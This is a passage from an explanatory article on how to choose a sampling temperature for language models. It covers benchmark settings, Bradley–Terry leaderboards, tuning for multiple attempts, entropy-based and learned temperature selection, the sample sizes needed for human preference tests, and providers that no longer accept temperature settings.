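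The temperature search has to be equally thorough for every model. Unequal searching was one of the complaints in the dispute over min-p sampling. It also helps to choose the temperatures on one set of prompts and compare the models on another, so that lucky scores in the search don't affect the comparison.

### The temperature people actually use

Testing each model at the temperature its product uses shows what users will get. Someone choosing between two chat services needs this comparison and doesn't need to know how either model would write at another temperature. It is also the only comparison an outsider can make for models that ignore temperature requests.

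The result reflects a product's default settings as much as the underlying model. Of the 25 models in Parikh's study that let users switch off step-by-step reasoning, 22 gave more conventional answers with their default settings than with reasoning off. The average score was 1.54 bits by default and 2.10 bits without reasoning. A researcher who attributes this difference to temperature or training would be wrong.

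Open models often have no single product setting, because several companies may host the same model. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning scored 1.90 bits through a public service but 3.57 when Parikh ran a compressed version locally. Default settings can also change after a test while the model stays the same. A comparison of products therefore needs to state when the test was run, and it is weak evidence for a developer who plans to use other settings.

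### What current benchmarks use

Schapiro and colleagues list the temperatures behind eight benchmarks.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Temperature |
|---|---|---|
| NoveltyBench | Variety and quality of repeated answers | 1.0 |
| Hivemind | Variety of repeated answers | 1.0 |
| Kombine | New concepts that combine unrelated things | 0.9 |
| EQ-Bench Creative Writing | Writing compared by a model judge | 0.7 |
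| Arena Creative Writing | Writing compared by users | 0.7 |
| LiveIdeaBench | Scientific ideas rated by model judges | Service default |
| Mazur Creative Writing | Stories rated by model judges | Not documented |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge and reasoning questions | 0 |

Most of these benchmarks use one temperature for all models, and the value suits what the benchmark measures. Diversity tests use 1.0, and a test with fixed correct answers uses 0. But combining the results mixes scores from the same model at different temperatures. High scores on EQ-Bench at 0.7 and NoveltyBench at 1.0 don't establish that a model can write well and vary its answers at the same temperature.

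Temperature can also vary within one benchmark. *CreativityPrism* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models on eight creative tasks, mostly at T = 0.75. It kept the original settings for two tasks, using T = 1.0 for one that measures how much a text overlaps with existing writing and T = 0 for one that asks for new solutions to mathematics problems. Its overall scores for quality, novelty and diversity can therefore mix results from several temperatures.

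Leaderboards based on human votes differ in how much they disclose. The current policy of Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, covers which models qualify and how often they appear, and it requires at least 1,000 votes for a rating. Neither the policy nor Arena's *FAQ* gives a temperature. Schapiro and colleagues give a temperature of 0.7 for creative writing, but Parikh's results suggest that this setting would have no effect on some models.

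*Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) reports that the organisers of a community vote on Basque language models gave every model the same system prompt, a temperature of 0.9 and a nucleus threshold of 0.95 to make the comparison fair. At 0.9, a model with sharpened probabilities, like B in the example, has an advantage over one like A.

Both leaderboards turn votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model i a strength θᵢ and assumes that

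P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θᵢ − θⱼ)))

The formula has no term for temperature, so θᵢ is the strength of model i at whatever temperature it ran at during the vote. The Basque ranking may not hold if the same models run at T = 0.2.

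## How should a temperature be chosen when metric and raters disagree?

The choice should depend on how the output will be used. If one reader gets one answer, the choice should follow that reader's judgement, unless someone can check whether the answer is correct. If a program or a person picks the best of several answers, the temperature should maximise the quality of the answer picked, which often means a higher setting. If the texts need to differ from one another, an average score can't determine the temperature, whether it comes from BLEU or from people. A few hundred blind comparisons can often settle a choice between two temperatures, but some leading models no longer accept a temperature setting.

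### Start from the use

| What happens to the output | Example | What to maximise |
|---|---|---|
| One reader sees one answer | A summary or an emergency warning | Ratings or choices by people like the reader |
| Someone or something picks one of several answers | Code that has to pass tests | Quality of the picked answer, at the real number of attempts |
| Readers see many outputs together | Story ideas for a writing class | Variety, among temperatures with acceptable quality |

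Researchers adopted BLEU and ROUGE to stand in for human judgement, so for a single answer these scores are no reason to overrule the raters. A factual check can be a reason, because raters can miss an invented date in a summary that reads well. A team can drop the temperatures whose outputs fail the check and let raters choose among the rest.

When a person will choose from several answers, the test should include that step, because they may not choose the best one, as when a tired editor picks from three headlines.

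When varied text is the goal, a team can agree on a minimum quality more easily than on exactly how much quality to trade for a given gain in diversity. In the earlier invented example, Model A had quality ratings of 6.6, 6.0 and 4.8 at temperatures of 0.3, 0.6 and 1.0, and its diversity was 0.30, 0.60 and 0.80. A team that considered only the average rating would choose T = 0.3. A team that wanted the most diverse text rated above 5.5 would choose T = 0.6 and get twice the diversity.

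### When answers can be checked

If the output can be graded with tests or known answers, choosing a temperature doesn't require BLEU or raters. Orly and colleagues found that each question usually has a single best temperature, which may be zero, but that the best setting for a whole test depends on the number of attempts. The table gives that setting when one correct attempt is enough.

| Model and test | 1 attempt | 16 attempts | 256 attempts | 1,024 attempts |
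|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, coding | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, coding | 0.1 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| GPT OSS 20B, coding | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Mistral 7B, mathematics | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| GPT OSS 20B, mathematics | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.2 |

The wrong temperature can greatly reduce the share of questions a model solves. On coding, Mistral solved 18.6% of the questions in one attempt at T = 0.3 and 14.3% at T = 1.0. With 512 attempts, it solved 66.0% at T = 0.3 and 89.1% at T = 1.0. These percentages exclude questions that the model almost never solved at any temperature. Small errors in temperature often have little effect, however. GPT OSS scored between 38.7% and 40.8% in one attempt at every temperature from 0.6 to 1.1.

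The number of attempts doesn't change the best temperature for any one question. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, point out that whatever raises the chance of success per attempt also raises the chance of at least one success. But the number of attempts can change the best temperature for a set of questions that vary in difficulty. Suppose a low temperature solves an easy question 90% of the time and a hard one 1% of the time, and a high temperature solves them 60% and 5% of the time. With one attempt per question, the average success rate is 46% at the low temperature and 33% at the high one. With 20 attempts, both temperatures almost always solve the easy question, but the high one is more likely to solve the hard question, so its average is 82%, compared with 59% for the low one.

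Orly and colleagues define a question's hardness as the number of attempts needed for a 63% chance of success at the best temperature for that question. Questions with a hardness far below the number of attempts available will succeed at almost any sensible temperature, and those with a hardness far above it will fail anyway. The choice of temperature therefore depends mostly on the questions in between.

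Harder questions also tend to have higher best temperatures. Excluding questions whose best temperature was close to zero, this pattern held for 11 of the 12 combinations of model and test. On the mathematics test, the average best temperature rose from 0.49 for Mistral's easiest questions to 0.70 for its hardest. The exception was Qwen3-8B on the same test, where the average fell from 1.14 to 0.99.

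Slocum and colleagues found a similar link for a different kind of temperature, which they train into the model to flatten its probabilities over whole texts. On a hard problem, the model's most common approach usually fails, so spreading attempts over other approaches helps until the added errors outweigh the benefit. Repetition also wastes attempts. When the ordinary model produced 128 solutions to a problem, 30% to 40% repeated earlier ones. This isn't a reason to raise ordinary temperature far for hard problems, because a setting of 1.2 did badly in nearly every test in the same experiments.

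Counting lucky guesses as correct can also lead to choosing a temperature that is too high. The third test that Orly and colleagues used has 15 answer options per question, and they kept only questions that were difficult for the models. Qwen3-8B did best on this test at T = 3.0 with 16 or more attempts. Random guessing would find the right option within 64 attempts 99% of the time, so some of the benefit of the higher temperature may come from guessing.

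The questions used for tuning don't have to match the real ones closely. Orly and colleagues distorted the mix of easy and hard questions, chose temperatures on the distorted mix and tested them on the original. Even with severe distortion, about 90% of trials lost less than 10% of performance. A team that can't tune can spread its attempts over many temperatures. For Mistral, 16 attempts spread evenly from T = 0.1 to T = 2.0 solved 41.9% of coding questions, compared with 47.5% at the best single temperature and 26.6% at T = 0.1.

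### Without labelled answers

Tuning normally requires correct answers for a set of test questions. Du, Yang and Welleck (2025), in *Optimizing Temperature for Language Models with Multi-Sample Inference*, instead look for the temperature at which the model's text starts to fall apart. Their method is for systems that take a majority vote or pick the best of many answers:

1. Choose a range of temperatures in steps of 0.1.
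2. Pick a question at random and generate one answer at each temperature. Repeat this about 40 times.
3. At every token of every answer, calculate the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, using only the 1,000 most probable tokens to save time.
4. Average the entropy at each temperature and take the logarithm.
5. Find the lowest temperature at which the curve of these logarithms starts to bend upwards.
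6. Use that temperature for majority voting, or add 0.1 for best-of-k.

The curve bends upwards where the percentage growth in entropy speeds up. Suppose the average entropy is 0.20, 0.26, 0.32, 0.38 and 0.60 at temperatures of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. The successive increases are 30%, 23%, 19% and 58%. The growth speeds up after T = 0.8, so the method selects 0.8 for voting and 0.9 for best-of-k.

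Entropy rises with temperature even when quality doesn't fall. To separate the two effects, Du and colleagues made the model follow text it had generated by greedy decoding and measured the entropy at higher temperatures. Entropy stayed low, so the sudden jump in entropy comes from the model continuing text that already contains bad tokens.

They tested 13 small open models on 200 mathematics problems with majority voting and 13 models on 100 programming problems with best-of-k, with four models in both groups. The chosen temperature came within two percentage points of the best accuracy for 12 of the 13 models on mathematics and 11 of the 13 on programming. The table shows the average accuracy lost compared with a full search.

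| Temperature | Mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 for every model | 3.5% | 10.7% |
| 0.7 for every model | 0.8% | 1.5% |
| 0.9 for every model | 3.1% | 0.9% |
| 1.1 for every model | 7.2% | 4.2% |
| Chosen by entropy | 0.3% | 0.5% |

The method beats the best fixed temperature by only about half a point on each task. Its main benefit is avoiding a bad guess when nobody knows whether the task needs 0.7 or 0.9. As a rough guide for voting and best-of-k, Du and colleagues suggest 0.5 to 0.7 for general models and 0.9 to 1.1 for models fine-tuned on the task.

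That guide compares different models on one task, so it doesn't contradict the link between hard questions and high temperatures, which applies to different questions for one model. Fine-tuning makes the task easier for a model, but it also makes the model more certain of each token, so the model can be sampled at a higher temperature before its text breaks down.

The method needs the model's token probabilities, which rules out many commercial services. It also doesn't measure what readers like. For a single answer to a single reader, the turning point is better treated as a sign of where quality collapses, and the best temperature may be well below it.

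### Learning a temperature from preferences

Tasks judged by taste have no correct answers, but preferences can be used instead. In *Adaptive Decoding via Latent Preference Optimization*, Dhuliawala, Kulikov and colleagues (2024) trained a small network to choose a temperature for each prompt. The network is added on top of Llama 3 8B, whose weights stay fixed, and assigns a probability to each of six temperatures from 0 to 1.0.

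For each training prompt, the system draws 16 responses at temperatures sampled from the network. A judge trained on preferences (a reward model) scores them, or an answer key does so for mathematics. The highest and lowest scores make a pair. With τ₁ for the temperature behind the better response, τ₂ for the one behind the worse response and P for the network's probabilities, training minimises

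−log σ( β log P(τ₁) − β log P(τ₂) )

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)) and β controls how strongly each pair counts. This makes τ₁ more likely relative to τ₂. If both responses came from the same temperature, the difference is zero and the pair teaches the network nothing.

A network that chooses the temperature needs losing responses as well as winning ones in its training data. Picking the best of 16 responses favours randomness, as best-of-k scoring does, and high temperatures produced the most winners on every task. A network trained only on winners therefore chose temperatures that were too high for school mathematics and reached 78.9% accuracy. When trained on losers as well, it reached 81.6%, the same as greedy decoding.

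The trained network chose low temperatures for mathematics, high ones for stories and mostly intermediate ones for general instructions. The table shows how often its responses beat those from a fixed temperature, with each tie counted as half a win.

| Fixed temperature | General instructions | Stories | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = 0 | 53.1% | 58.8% | 50.7% |
| T = 0.4 | 50.8% | 57.1% | 51.1% |
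| T = 0.8 | 52.8% | 54.6% | 51.4% |
| T = 1.0 | 54.9% | 52.1% | 51.8% |

The first two columns are based on 1,000 prompts each, so their margin of error is about three points. On stories, the network clearly beat T = 0 but did not clearly beat T = 1.0. Someone who used T = 0 for mathematics and T = 1.0 for stories would have done about as well. The network is more useful when prompts of all kinds arrive unsorted.

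A second version chooses a new temperature for every token. It lost to a fixed T = 1.0 on stories, winning 47.3% of comparisons, but it suits tasks where some parts of the output are tightly constrained and others are open-ended. When every sentence of a story had to begin with "Ab", this version used an average temperature of 0.21 for the first token of a sentence and 0.55 for the rest.

No people judged these responses. The same reward model picked the training pairs for stories and general instructions and graded the results, so the win rates show that the network learned to raise that model's scores. If the reward model scores long or familiar text higher, the network will learn whichever temperature produces it. The reward model also scores each response separately, so it doesn't reward variety between answers.

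Human preferences could replace the reward model, but raters would have to read 64,000 responses to find the best and worst of 16 for each of the main experiment's 4,000 training prompts. A team that needs one setting for one task can manage with far fewer responses.

### A small human sweep

When a metric and some early ratings point to different temperatures, the disagreement has already narrowed the question. A direct comparison of those two settings is the cheapest way to settle it. If nobody has rated anything yet, a wider first round makes sense:

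1. Choose temperatures across the whole plausible range, such as 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0. BLEU shouldn't remove any of them beforehand, as it did in the emergency-warning study. A model judge can safely remove settings that produce nonsense.
2. Use real prompts from the task, and keep the model, the length limit and the nucleus threshold fixed.
3. Draw new outputs for every comparison, so that the result doesn't depend on a few texts.
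4. Show two outputs side by side without their temperatures, and shuffle which one appears on the left.
5. Ask about the actual use, such as "Which of these would you send?", and let raters reject both.
6. Run a larger comparison between the two leading temperatures, with new prompts.

The size of that last comparison depends on how small a preference the team wants to detect. Let p be the true share of comparisons that the better temperature wins. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting the preference, the number of independent comparisons is

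n = [ (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5) ]²

| True preference | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 52% to 48% | about 4,900 |
| 55% to 45% | about 780 |
| 60% to 40% | about 190 |
| 70% to 30% | about 47 |

Detecting a gap half as large takes roughly four times as many comparisons. With 780 comparisons, a temperature needs about 53.5% of the choices to win convincingly, and with 190 it needs about 57%. An even split after 190 comparisons makes a large preference unlikely, so the team can reasonably choose on other grounds, such as variety. It doesn't prove that the temperatures are equally good, because a true preference of 55% could easily produce the same split.

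These numbers hold only if every comparison is independent. If m people judge the same pair of outputs and their choices correlate at r, the team needs 1 + (m − 1)r times as many judgements. With three people per pair and a correlation of 0.2, roughly the level of agreement in the news experiment by Zhang and colleagues, 780 judgements become about 1,090. A team with enough prompts can therefore save judgements by collecting one on each of 780 different pairs. Testing several pairs of temperatures also requires more comparisons for each. With a correction for three tests, detecting a 55% preference takes about 1,040 comparisons per pair of temperatures.

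If variety matters, raters need to see several outputs for the same prompt together. They could compare four outputs from one temperature with four from another, and say how many in each set are usable and how much the usable ones differ. The two questions should stay separate. Slocum and colleagues had a model judge rate the diversity of responses in groups of four, and its ratings for variety of content fell at the highest temperatures. A rater given four pieces of nonsense may likewise call them all the same.

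It also makes sense to check that a higher temperature adds variety before accepting any loss of quality. *Auxiliary-Hyperparameter-Free Sampling* (Cai, Lin and colleagues, 2025) found that answers to common-sense questions were already varied in wording at T = 0.5. Higher temperatures added almost no further variety and clearly reduced accuracy.

Sometimes temperature is the wrong setting to change. In *Expressing Social Emotions*, Bhattacharyya, Mehta and colleagues (2026) asked six models to answer a survey about emotions as people from the United States, Mexico and Chile. The models' answers varied much less than those of the 598 real participants, and raising the temperature did little to change that. It brought the overall pattern of answers closer to the human one for only one model, while asking the Latin American questions in English instead of Spanish brought it closer for all six.

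### Whether the model accepts a temperature

In 2024, commercial guides recommended a low temperature for analytical tasks and one close to 1.0 for creative tasks, according to Dhuliawala and colleagues. Anthropic has since withdrawn the setting from several of its Claude models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, accepted either a temperature or a nucleus threshold but not both, according to Anthropic's migration guide. In 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 returned an error for any non-default value of temperature, top-p or top-k, AI Beat (2026) reported. Anthropic's advice, quoted in the same report, was to leave the settings out and "use prompting to guide the model's behavior".

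OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* lists the same three settings as unsupported for this next-generation model. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many companies' models, ignores a requested temperature for this one without returning an error. Users can still set "effort", which OpenRouter describes for Opus 4.7 as the remaining control over the overall response. Effort isn't a substitute for temperature, because it doesn't directly set how random the word choices are.

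Anthropic isn't alone in this. In Parikh's one-word census, requests for T = 0 had no clear effect on any GPT model from GPT-5 on. Teams still have full control over the temperature of open models they run on their own computers.

A temperature sweep can be ruined if the system ignores the setting without warning. All five batches of text would come from the default temperature, and the researcher might conclude that temperature affects neither BLEU scores nor human ratings. A quick check is to send one short, open request, such as "Name a tree", 50 times at the lowest setting and 50 times at the highest. If the answers are equally varied, the setting may have no effect. However, a model that always says "oak" would give the same result even if the setting worked, so it is safer to try several different requests.

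If a model has no temperature setting, a team can use the same blind comparisons to choose between prompts. For more variety, it could compare its usual prompt with one that asks for several different answers at once. In the experiments on verbalized sampling, prompts of this kind made poems and jokes more varied.
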